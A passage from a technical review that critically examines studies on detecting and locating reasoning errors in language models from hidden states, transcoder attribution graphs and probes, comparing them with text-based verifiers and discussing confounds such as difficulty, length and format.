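| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 0.23 | 49% |
| Without topological statistics | 0.909 | 0.27 | 39% |

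No family of statistics is essential, so the families must overlap a good deal. The topological statistics matter least, although they are the ones that describe the shape of the graph. Some of the node statistics, such as the average feature activation, barely depend on the graph. A classifier that used only transcoder activations might have done nearly as well with much less computation, but the paper doesn't test one.

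Some of the measurements may also reflect how much text the model has processed. With 128 active features per layer and 32 layers, each token adds up to 4,096 active features, so the number of features before pruning grows roughly with the length of the text. This number is one of five that the paper highlights as differing between correct and wrong GSM8K steps. Part of the difference could arise because errors are more common in long problems or late in a solution. Length is unlikely to explain everything, because CRV kept a clear lead over the baselines when arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators were tested separately. A baseline that used only the length of the text and the position of the step would have helped show how much these two factors explain.

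Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token before each step, which for the first step was the last token of the question. In each pair, the graph from before the step comes first.

| Task | AUROC | PR-AUC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.687 / 0.759 | 0.018 / 0.010 | 77% / 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.860 / 0.925 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 48% / 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.703 / 0.702 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 85% / 80% |

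Graphs taken after the step do better than earlier ones in only five of the table's nine comparisons, and on GSM8K the two have practically the same AUROC. The paper describes the advantage of the later graphs as clear and consistent, which is true in arithmetic but not over the whole table.

The CRV paper compares the graph to an execution trace, which programmers use to see where a program went wrong. But a graph from before the step can't contain a record of a mistake the model hasn't made yet. It may instead reflect the difficulty of the next operation or the model's uncertainty about how to continue. On GSM8K, difficulty and uncertainty could account for the whole result. In arithmetic, the finished step adds some signal, though the earlier graph already gives most of it.

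### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task mostly fails on the others. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training data | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

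The classifier trained on arithmetic scores 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy score, which needs no training. Transfer between Boolean and GSM8K problems is worse than chance in both directions. Training on all three tasks restores nearly all of the arithmetic result and slightly improves the GSM8K result, but recovers only a small part of the loss on Boolean problems. Joint training doesn't show that CRV can handle a new task, because the training data includes examples from all three.

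Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning produce different patterns in the computation, and that one classifier can learn several of them. The results fit this conclusion, but they could also reflect differences in the length and format of the text, which affect many of the measurements, such as the number of edges. A decision tree that learns a cut-off from short expressions may misjudge word problems even if the mistakes are similar. Transfer was best between Boolean and arithmetic problems, where the prompts are nearly identical and the model lays out its solutions in a similar way. Rescaling each measurement within its task before training would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, a user would need new labelled steps for each new kind of problem.

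Zhao and colleagues also reduce all the measurements to two dimensions and plot the steps. Wrong steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, and another part of the plot contains only correct steps. They read this as a sign that many errors are near misses, with graphs much like those of valid steps. The region with only correct steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few hundred wrong steps would cover less of the plot than thousands of correct ones even if both came from the same distribution.

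### Weak probes and missing baselines

The two trained probes did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56 on all three tasks, barely above chance. Of all the layers, layer 0 worked best on the Boolean and GSM8K tasks. This layer holds the token embeddings before the model has processed them. Averaged over a step, these embeddings record little more than which tokens the step contains, so a probe trained on them makes no use of the model's computation.

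Other work suggests that the hidden states contain much more information than this. Yuan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.811 with a linear probe on a Llama model of the same version and size, though they predicted whether whole solutions to MATH problems had the right answer. Ni and colleagues used probes to detect wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions, with a PR-AUC of 0.65 to 0.67, where chance was 0.06. CRV reached 0.14 on GSM8K with nearly the same chance level. The gap is very large, although this is not a controlled comparison because the models, labels and amounts of training data all differ.

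The probes may have been weak because they had too few training examples. The Boolean training set contained only about 200 wrong steps, from which a linear probe must learn 4,097 parameters, while CRV's classifier uses about 55 inputs. However, Yuan and colleagues needed only 20 training problems to reach an AUROC of 0.956 with a small Qwen model. CRV's lead over these probes is therefore weak evidence that a graph contains more information than the hidden states behind it.

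Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with a process reward model. On Ni and colleagues' GSM8K steps, the best process reward model did slightly better than the probes. A short program can check most steps in the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, and Zhao and colleagues used one to label their data, so CRV isn't needed to find these errors. Its value depends on whether its graphs help explain the errors, and the researchers present it mainly as a scientific instrument.

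CRV also uses some of the model's output. Its global statistics include the probability of the top next token and the entropy, which an output-based check could use too. In arithmetic, the AUROC was still 0.896 without any of the global statistics, so most of the result there doesn't depend on them. The paper doesn't report this test for the other two tasks. CRV learned from labelled steps, but all five baselines that used logits were fixed formulas, so a gradient boosting classifier trained on the logits alone would have been a fairer comparison.

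### Fidelity and cost

An explanation based on these graphs is only as good as the transcoders used to build them. Zhao and colleagues show that the training loss levelled off, but they don't report how much of Llama's computation the transcoders reproduce. They acknowledge that the features are only one possible way to break up the computation. The influence of the error nodes is also one of CRV's inputs, so the classifier may partly be detecting text that the transcoders handle badly rather than bad reasoning.

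The graph also leaves out how the model computes its attention weights, because the method holds them fixed. The graph can show that an earlier number influenced the result, but not why an attention head put its weight on that number instead of another. If a model loses track of a pair of parentheses, the cause may well be in how it computed those weights.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used attribution graphs to investigate why models preferred a wrong token to a better one, but a substantial share of the failures on MATH remained unexplained. Its graphs were coarser than CRV's, with whole hidden states as nodes instead of transcoder features. The paper suggests that numerical errors need a more detailed analysis, so transcoder features might explain more of them.

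Graph-based verification takes too much computation for everyday use. Zhao et al. say it takes orders of magnitude more than methods that use text or hidden states. The transcoders need to be trained only once for each model, but every step needs its own graph, and each graph requires many backward passes through the network. Even with a model of only 2 billion parameters, He et al. skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. A single step in the long traces of current reasoning models can easily exceed that length.

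### Follow-up work in 2026

*CodeCircuit* is the closest to a replication, although it shares an author with the CRV paper. It applied nearly the same method to short programs written by Google's Gemma 2 2B, with each line of code as a step and GPT-4o as the judge. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. The best baselines scored 0.514, 0.575 and 0.591, but none of them was a trained probe or a process reward model. At 95% recall, the false positive rate was between 78% and 81% in all three languages, about as high as CRV's on GSM8K.

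The labels are also a problem, because GPT-4o was told to mark a line that violated the task, and every line after it, as wrong. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising late lines, which have more active features because more text comes before them. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as the Python programs got longer. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works better on complex code, but the classifier could produce the same pattern by picking up on line position.

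Transfer was weak again. Classifiers trained on one programming language scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on another, even though the tasks were the same. *CodeCircuit* calls the signals robust across languages because these scores beat a baseline that uses token probabilities, but most of the advantage was gone. In its two-dimensional plots, the correct lines of code form a dense cluster and the wrong ones spread around it, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues saw with CRV.

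Researchers at Michigan State University and MIT who did not work on CRV used attribution graphs to check answers based on retrieved documents. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B answered questions that required facts from several passages. The graphs behind correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while those behind wrong answers were more fragmented and depended more on a few central nodes. A classifier trained on 500 graphs per dataset was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. This supports, in a different task, the general idea that failures change the structure of the graph. But the study judged whole answers rather than individual steps, and it did not compare the classifier with a probe.

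Subhnil and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether transcoders add anything to hidden states, though they did not build graphs. Their classifier used the transcoder activations of a failed trace to predict whether the model never had a realistic chance of solving the problem or lost that chance partway through. It beat the best baseline without internal states by 0.055 in AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.049 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Only the larger model's result met the threshold of 0.05 that they had set in advance. The same classifier did worse with ordinary hidden states from the same layers. However, the transcoder input was 40 to 64 times as wide, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that its width explains part of the difference. They did not try a random encoding of the same width, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the transcoder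 features.

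## Whether internal signals reveal errors that output-based checks miss

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model had to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly found 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get 7,800 litres a week, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. A probe on its hidden states gave the trace an error score of 0.932 out of 1. But the error is also visible in the text, so a verifier that read the line would probably have caught it too. Claims about hidden errors often don't distinguish between comparing a probe with the model's stated confidence and comparing it with a verifier that reads the text.

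### Five ways to miss an error

An output-based check can miss a wrong step in at least five ways:

- The final answer is right, so checking the answer finds nothing.
- The model states high confidence.
- The model gave the tokens of the wrong step high probabilities.
- A simple text classifier, which may count words or measure length, finds nothing unusual.
- A strong verifier reads the problem and the trace, checks the reasoning, and still accepts the step.

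Only the last of the five checks comes close to showing that an error is hard to find in the text. The other four have known weaknesses. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues) notes that confidence derived from token probabilities is often miscalibrated, and that style can influence checks on the text, including reward models and AI judges.

Several recent studies compare internal signals with different output-based checks. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) tests an internal verifier, Gnosis, against reward models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how much hidden states add to a combination of output-based signals. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to Transactions on Machine Learning Research, tests whether a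 probe's score changes when new facts make an unchanged line false.

| Study | What the labels record | Output-based checks in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (CRV) | validity of each step | token probabilities |
| Ni and colleagues (*ReProbe*) | validity of each step | process reward models, token probabilities |
| Yuan and colleagues | final answer | stated confidence, token probabilities, agreement between samples, word counts |
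| Subhnil and colleagues | final answer | a classifier on eleven features of the text |
| *HSRM* | final answer | small text verifiers, a process reward model |
| Ghasemabadi and Niu | final answer | token probabilities, reward models, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Li and colleagues | factual or multiple-choice answer | text, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples, combined |
| *Outcome Is Not Verification* | validity of each step | none |

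Studies with outcome labels can't show that a probe catches wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because their labels count those solutions as correct. Only the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues have both step labels and an output-based method for comparison, and neither includes a generative verifier.

### What hidden states can add in principle

Since running a text through the model again reproduces its hidden states, the states h are a fixed function of the text x for a given model, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

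I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

Here Y is the label, such as whether a step is wrong, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to probes. A reader who has the text, the weights and unlimited computing power can't learn anything new from the hidden states.

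Such a reader can judge local validity without the weights, because whether 36 − 8 = 26 follows from the earlier lines doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. Continuation value, however, depends on the model as well as the text.

But real verifiers have limited computing power. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document and its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can learn little from the encrypted one. Similarly, hidden states may contain results that a text verifier would have to compute for itself.

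Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. The analyst first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. In the notation of Hewitt and colleagues, the uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in the family has used an input R is

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R)

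and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Suppose half of the steps in a dataset are wrong multiplications, such as 17 × 23 = 381. Without any input, a predictor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a step is wrong. Suppose also that logistic regression on word counts reduces this to 0.97 bits, and logistic regression on hidden states reduces it to 0.60 bits. The usable information is then 0.03 bits in the word counts and 0.40 bits in the hidden states. But a program that can multiply can check every step from the text alone, so for that program the text contains the full bit.

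Usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing an input can't create new information but can make existing information easier to use. *HSRM* similarly suggests that a text-only verifier may have to infer what the hidden states already contain. How much the hidden states add therefore depends on the text verifier they are compared with, and they may add less as text verifiers improve.

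Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to measure what a representation adds, which they call conditional probing. They train one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden states, then take the difference in performance:

gain = performance(B and h) − performance(B)

This method differs from comparing a probe on h with a probe on B. For example, a word's identity usually reveals its part of speech. A representation that encoded only the exceptions would predict part of speech worse on its own than the word's identity does, but it would supply exactly the information that the word's identity lacks. In the language model RoBERTa, the method showed that part-of-speech information beyond what the word supplies remains available in deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had suggested.

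### Why equal accuracy does not settle the matter

An internal verifier that performs as well as a text verifier may be redundant or very useful, depending on which errors each one catches. Suppose there are 100 wrong steps and each verifier catches 70. The table shows two possible overlaps between the errors they catch.

| Wrong steps | Independent misses | Nearly the same misses |
|---|---|---|
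| Caught by both | 49 | 68 |
| Caught only by the text verifier | 21 | 2 |
| Caught only by the internal verifier | 21 | 2 |
| Missed by both | 9 | 28 |
| Caught by at least one | 91 | 72 |

In the middle column, each verifier catches 70% of the errors that the other misses, and together they catch 91 errors. In the right-hand column, the internal verifier adds only two errors to those the text verifier catches. An internal verifier that catches fewer errors overall can add more. If it caught only 30 errors, but 25 of them were among the 30 that the text verifier missed, the total would be 95.

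Using both verifiers also produces more false alarms. If each flags 5% of the correct steps, a user who acts on either flag could face false alarms on up to 10% of them. The text verifier alone would also catch more errors if it could flag 10% of the correct steps, so a fair comparison must hold the false alarm rate constant.

A decisive test would therefore work as follows:

1. Have the model write its own traces, and label every step for local validity, including the steps behind right answers.
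2. Train a strong text verifier on traces by the same model, and combine it with the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the position of the step.
3. Add the internal signal and count how many more wrong steps the combination catches on new problems at the same false alarm rate.
4. Repeat the comparison with a second text verifier in place of the internal signal, and then with the hidden states of another model that reads the trace.

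If the internal signal adds more than either replacement, the computation of the model that wrote the trace contains information that these text readers don't easily recover. None of the studies in the first table runs the whole test. Ni and colleagues combined a process reward model with a probe, which covers part of the third stage but not the fourth.

### Adding hidden states to a combined baseline

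Li and colleagues come closest to directly measuring what internal signals add to output-based checks, though they studied factual errors rather than wrong reasoning steps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B two cybersecurity tasks, one open-ended and one multiple-choice. In the open-ended task, the model had to give the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its name and description. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist.

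The output-based baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, signals from generation and sampling, and the prompt. The generation and sampling signals included token scores, agreement between repeated samples and, in the open-ended task, stated confidence. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each kind of information and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on hidden states, and measured the increase in AUROC.

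| Task | Increase for Qwen | Increase for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four confidence intervals lie above zero, so the hidden states added something. But they added almost nothing on the identifier task, even though they were better at detecting errors there. A probe's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds.

The identifier task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifiers in the response already had an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could partly learn which ones were fake.

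On the multiple-choice task, the gain depended on how much text the baseline used. In the main test, the baseline used the text of the option the model selected. When Li and colleagues added the model's full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of it had come from leaving out the rest of the response. The remaining gain may also be too high, because the baseline represented text by the frequency of words and short character sequences, while a capable language model could have used its own knowledge to judge the answer. But the hidden-state score came from one layer and a simple classifier, so a better probe might increase the gain.

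The evidence from reasoning traces is less direct. Subhnil and colleagues also found that adding a probe's score to their text features improved predictions of final answers, although the probe alone predicted them only slightly better than the text features did.

### Comparison with stronger text readers

Ghasemabadi and Niu tested Gnosis against stronger baselines, including two 8-billion-parameter reward models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters. It compresses the last layer's hidden states and the attention weights from every layer to a fixed size, then uses them to estimate the probability that the whole answer is correct.

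On competition mathematics answers by Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the better reward model and 0.79 for a measure based on token probabilities. On answers by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gnosis reached 0.93 and Gemini 0.84. But on answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Gemini reached 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gemini also did better on gpt-oss-20b's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, and on trivia answers by the smallest Qwen model.

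The mathematics result for gpt-oss-20b is hard to interpret. Gemini's PR-AUC was 0.98 for correct answers and 0.64 for wrong ones, while Gnosis scored 0.86 on both. This difference suggests that the two may have judged sets of answers with different error rates.

Even where Gnosis did better, the comparison doesn't show how much internal access helped, because Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on answers from the model it would judge but did not retrain the reward models or Gemini. The comparison in *ReProbe* had the same imbalance.

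Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating it. They trained Gnosis on Qwen3-1.7B and used it to judge answers by Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. The two models' hidden states differ in size, so the smaller model presumably read the larger one's finished answers, which would make this setup an output-based check by the definitions used here.

| Verifier for answers by Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
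|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis on the 4B model's own states | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gnosis on the 1.7B model's states | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Reward model, 8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, rather than those of a smaller model reading the same text, raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. Gnosis kept most of its lead over the reward model when the smaller model read the text, so the lead seems to come from how the researchers trained Gnosis and from the usefulness of hidden states in general. The two Qwen models are closely related, and a reader from another family might do worse. All of these scores are for whole answers, so they don't show which verifier is better at finding wrong steps.

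### An early signal of wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues make one of the clearest claims that a model's hidden states contain signs of error that its text does not. They trained logistic regressions on traces for 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and tested them on others. Each label recorded whether the final answer was wrong. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-3B.

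| Method, using the full trace | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | 0.823 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.721 |
| Unsupervised probe on hidden states | 0.718 |
| Probability of the whole trace | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, wrong traces averaged 4.55 and correct ones 4.87. The ratings distinguished wrong traces from correct ones somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.674. About 65% of wrong traces had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5. The paper doesn't give the same figure for correct traces, so it is unclear how much more common this combination is among wrong traces, if at all.

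A probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.787, while a text classifier reached only 0.590. Yuan and colleagues call this difference a "concealment gap", but the experiment doesn't show that the model is concealing anything, or that it could have reported the signal if asked differently.

The text classifier was also very weak. It used logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give less weight to words common across texts. It can't work out that 52 × 5 is 260 or tell whether a first step sets up the right equation. It also apparently received only the first step, while the hidden state depends on the problem too. The gap of 0.197 therefore shows that word counts in the first step miss something, but not that a person or a language model would miss it when given both the problem and the step.

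The samples are also small. The first-step probe's score of 0.787 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840, and one table lists it with a sample of 89 traces. The comparison with the text classifier gives the same probe score but a sample size of 200, so the probe's and classifier's scores may come from different traces. The classifier's score has no interval, but with 200 traces, about half of them wrong, its uncertainty would be roughly ±0.08.

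The sample size also matters for the claim that the first step already provides 98% of the full trace's predictive performance. That percentage is the first step's AUROC of 0.787 divided by 0.800, the full-trace AUROC for the 89 traces. The headline full-trace AUROC is higher, at 0.953. Measured as improvement over the chance level of 0.5, the first step achieves 96% of the full-trace improvement on the 89 traces, but only 63% of the improvement in the headline result. The paper does not explain how the 89 traces were chosen or why the full-trace probe did so much worse on them.

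The length limit may explain the difference. The experiments capped solutions at 512 tokens, and a solution that reaches the cap breaks off before it gives an answer. If such solutions count as wrong, a probe at the last token can identify them just because they stop mid-reasoning, which would inflate the full-trace score. The lower score on the 89 traces would then make sense if most of them were complete.

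The results for larger models are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same series solved 53%. Yet the larger model's probe had the highest AUROC of all nine, 0.977. Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models represent errors more linearly. But the larger model's surprisingly low score may mean that many of its supposed errors are unfinished or badly formatted answers. Counting those answers would help show which explanation is right.

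### Difficulty, length and format

A probe can predict wrong answers by recognising hard problems. To test this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems with both right and wrong solutions. All solutions to one problem share its difficulty, so difficulty can't explain differences in the probe's scores for them.

The table gives the average probe scores and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column converts d into an approximate AUROC, assuming that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread:

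AUROC ≈ Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Model | Problems with mixed results | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper's text reports a significant effect with d between 0.55 and 0.83, but its table lists 0.13 for the 14-billion-parameter model and no value above 0.69. For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 mixed problems, d was −0.30, so wrong solutions scored slightly lower than correct ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

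Three of the five models thus show a modest signal beyond problem difficulty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC in the control was about 0.65, far below the 0.956 it reached across different problems. The comparison is rough because the control used few problems and more random sampling, but it suggests that much of the probe's success comes from separating hard problems from easy ones. For one model, the *HSRM* verifier also did poorly at ranking different solutions to the same problem. Difficulty could also explain why Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own states in mathematics.

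Length could also explain part of these results. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between right and wrong traces in the number of tokens or the share of numbers in the first steps they compared, but they had so few traces that they could have missed a moderate difference. Subhnil and colleagues, with far more data, statistically removed the effect of five variables, including trace length, answer form and problem difficulty. The AUROC of their probe fell from about 0.81 to between 0.72 and 0.73. Most of its advantage over chance therefore remained, though more than a quarter overlapped with those variables.

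A probe may also be detecting the format of a task rather than the reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to identify three types of reasoning: deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. Each type came from a different dataset, and the probe was 100% accurate. After they removed the linear effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length, its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

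The fall to chance doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about reasoning. Each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, so the experiment can't separate reasoning type from dataset, and removing the effect of the dataset also removed the differences between the types. In effect, the procedure subtracts each type's average hidden state from the states of that type. A linear probe would then do badly even if the original states had contained a perfect record of the reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they did not try removing only the effects of length and the number of options.

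Error detection has the same problem when a test mixes datasets with different error rates. For example, a test might combine 1,000 steps from an easy dataset, 5% of them wrong, with 1,000 from a hard one, 50% of them wrong. A probe that gave every step from the hard dataset one score and every step from the easy dataset a lower one would have an AUROC of 0.78, even though it could not tell right steps from wrong ones within either dataset. Ni and colleagues avoided this by reporting each dataset separately, but differences between topics within a dataset can have a similar effect.

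Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how much of a probe's performance simple features of the text can explain. The performance of a classifier on those features is the floor, and the best possible performance from the full input is the ceiling. The normalised score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier on short sequences of words and characters was already 97% to 99% accurate, so the probes' success there is little evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond surface wording. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, while the probes reached 97%. With the ceiling set to 100%, the normalised score is 0.94. This is much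 stronger evidence, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help with translations.

The error signal that Yuan and colleagues found does poorly on a comparable test. Probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. Probes trained on ARC itself reached 0.54 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The signal may be specific to each subject, or it may partly reflect features of the mathematics problems and their format.

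### Judging a step or forecasting the answer

Even if a probe does more than pick up on difficulty, length and format, it may be predicting whether the final answer will be correct rather than detecting an error in the current step. Yuan and colleagues describe the first-step signal as appearing before any error is visible in the text. If the first step is correct, the probe has only predicted that the model will fail later. Their data has no step labels, so we can't tell from it how often the first step was already wrong.

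*Outcome Is Not Verification* tries to separate judging from forecasting by changing the facts of a problem while keeping the wording of a step fixed. For example, the solution line "a + b = 10" is true if the problem gives a = 4 and b = 6, but false if b is changed to 7. A classifier that saw only the line would have to give it the same score in both cases.

The experiments used thousands of such pairs of problems in arithmetic and formal logic. For each pair, a program produced a correct solution to each version and a third that mixed steps from one version into the other. Some of the misplaced steps were on a side branch that the final answer didn't depend on, so the answer was still right. Others were needed for the answer, which came out wrong.

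The researchers ran these solutions through Qwen3-4B and averaged its hidden states over each step. They then trained linear probes on the same steps, labeling each step either by whether the final answer was right or by whether the step itself was valid. The table gives the results of the large experiments, each from a single run.

| Test | Trained on final answers | Trained on step validity |
|---|---|---|
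| Valid version of a line scores higher, arithmetic | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| Valid version of a line scores higher, logic | 99.5% | 100% |
| AUROC among traces with the same outcome, arithmetic | 0.679 | 0.730 |
| AUROC among traces with the same outcome, logic | 0.697 | 0.975 |

The same-line test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the false version of a line often comes from a solution with a wrong final answer. In those cases, a probe that predicts whether the final answer is right would rank the pair correctly even if it couldn't detect the error in the line. To control for this, the lower two rows show how well the probe separates valid from invalid steps, calculated separately for traces with right and wrong final answers and then averaged. A probe that recognised only whether the final answer was right would score 0.5.

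In logic, the probe trained on final answers is almost perfect on the same-line test but scores only 0.697 when the outcome is held fixed. Training on step validity instead raises this score to 0.975, so Qwen's hidden states contain a lot of information about validity that the probe did not learn to use from outcome labels. In arithmetic, training on step validity helps much less, and the resulting probe reaches only 0.730. Both improvements were about as large when the test solutions used a written format that was absent from training.

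Validity means something slightly different in this experiment than in this report. The program compared each step with the correct solution, even after the trace had gone wrong, so a line that correctly follows from an earlier false result can count as invalid. The probe may therefore get credit for detecting an earlier error.

The experiment shows that hidden states can reflect more than the wording of a step, but it doesn't show that they reveal errors that a text verifier would miss. A program with access to the problem could label every line, and the manuscript doesn't compare against a text verifier. Qwen also read the solutions instead of writing them, so its token probabilities might have exposed the false lines too.

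## Whether internal signals can locate the first wrong step

A probe can detect that a trace is failing without showing where it went wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared the average probe scores of right and wrong traces at each step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was widest at step 1 (0.41), while for Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. A user who assumed the error was at the first high score would tend to pick an early step for the smaller model and a late one for the larger, regardless of where the errors were.

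### Why locating an error is harder than detecting it

Suppose a verifier flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones, and a user treats the first flag as the location of the first error. If the first error is at step 10, the verifier finds it only by flagging none of the nine earlier steps and then flagging step 10. If false alarms are independent, the probability of no earlier flag is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the verifier finds the first error 0.63 × 0.8, or 50%, of the time. If the first error is at step 30, this drops to 18%.

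Verifiers that read text have the same difficulty. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of traces from tool-using AI agents, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time.

Early errors are especially easy to miss. *TrajAudit* (2026), a text-based method for diagnosing failed coding agents, located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a trace but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When its prediction was incorrect, the predicted step came after the actual error in 81% of cases, by an average of 14.5 steps. An early mistake in a plan may have no visible effect until much later.

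Probes show a similar pattern. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on step labels from Claude 4.5, treating each sentence as a step. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed cut-off caught 31% to 34% of the wrong steps in the first third of a trace and over 80% of those in the last third. But the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last, so the probes were better at ranking wrong steps above correct ones early in a trace. Errors are rarer there, and most of them probably scored above the correct steps around them but below the cut-off. A lower cut-off for early steps would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

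Giving a verifier credit for a nearby step doesn't necessarily improve its score relative to chance. Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so they also scored their text-reading monitors with a tolerance of one step. When the monitors weren't given an answer to guide them, this raised their success rate by 11.1 percentage points but raised the rate expected by chance by 13.6 points.

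### The first error and the unrecoverable step

Whether a verifier can locate the error also depends on which step it is supposed to find. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in step 3. From steps 4 to 11, a third of its continuations still correct the slip and reach the right answer. In step 12 the model uses the false result in a long calculation, and from then on almost no continuation succeeds. The verifier could be asked to find either the first error, in step 3, or the step that makes the trace unrecoverable, step 12. A trace can also become unrecoverable without an invalid step, if the model chooses a sound method that it can't carry out.

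Someone reviewing a proof needs to find the first error, but restarting the model from a point where it can still succeed requires finding the step it can't recover from.

The two targets also require different information. A careful reader can judge local validity from the problem and the text so far. The unrecoverable step depends on the model's chances of success at later points in the same trace. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the text so far can exactly compute the highest of those later chances while it still depends on how the trace continues. A verifier that runs alongside the model can therefore only estimate whether a trace is beyond recovery, but this limit doesn't apply to a verifier that receives the finished trace.

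### GeoReason: errors as jumps in a path

GeoReason, which Alvarez and Baheri released in May 2026, is a method for locating the first error in a reasoning trace. It averages the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each step, so a trace of 12 steps becomes a path of 12 vectors through the space of hidden states. It then searches this path for an unusual jump.

These vectors also vary with topic, wording and length. To remove some of that variation, one version of the method, called the teacher, centres each trace on its own correct steps:

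h̃ₜ = (hₜ − h̄₀) / (σ₀ + ε)

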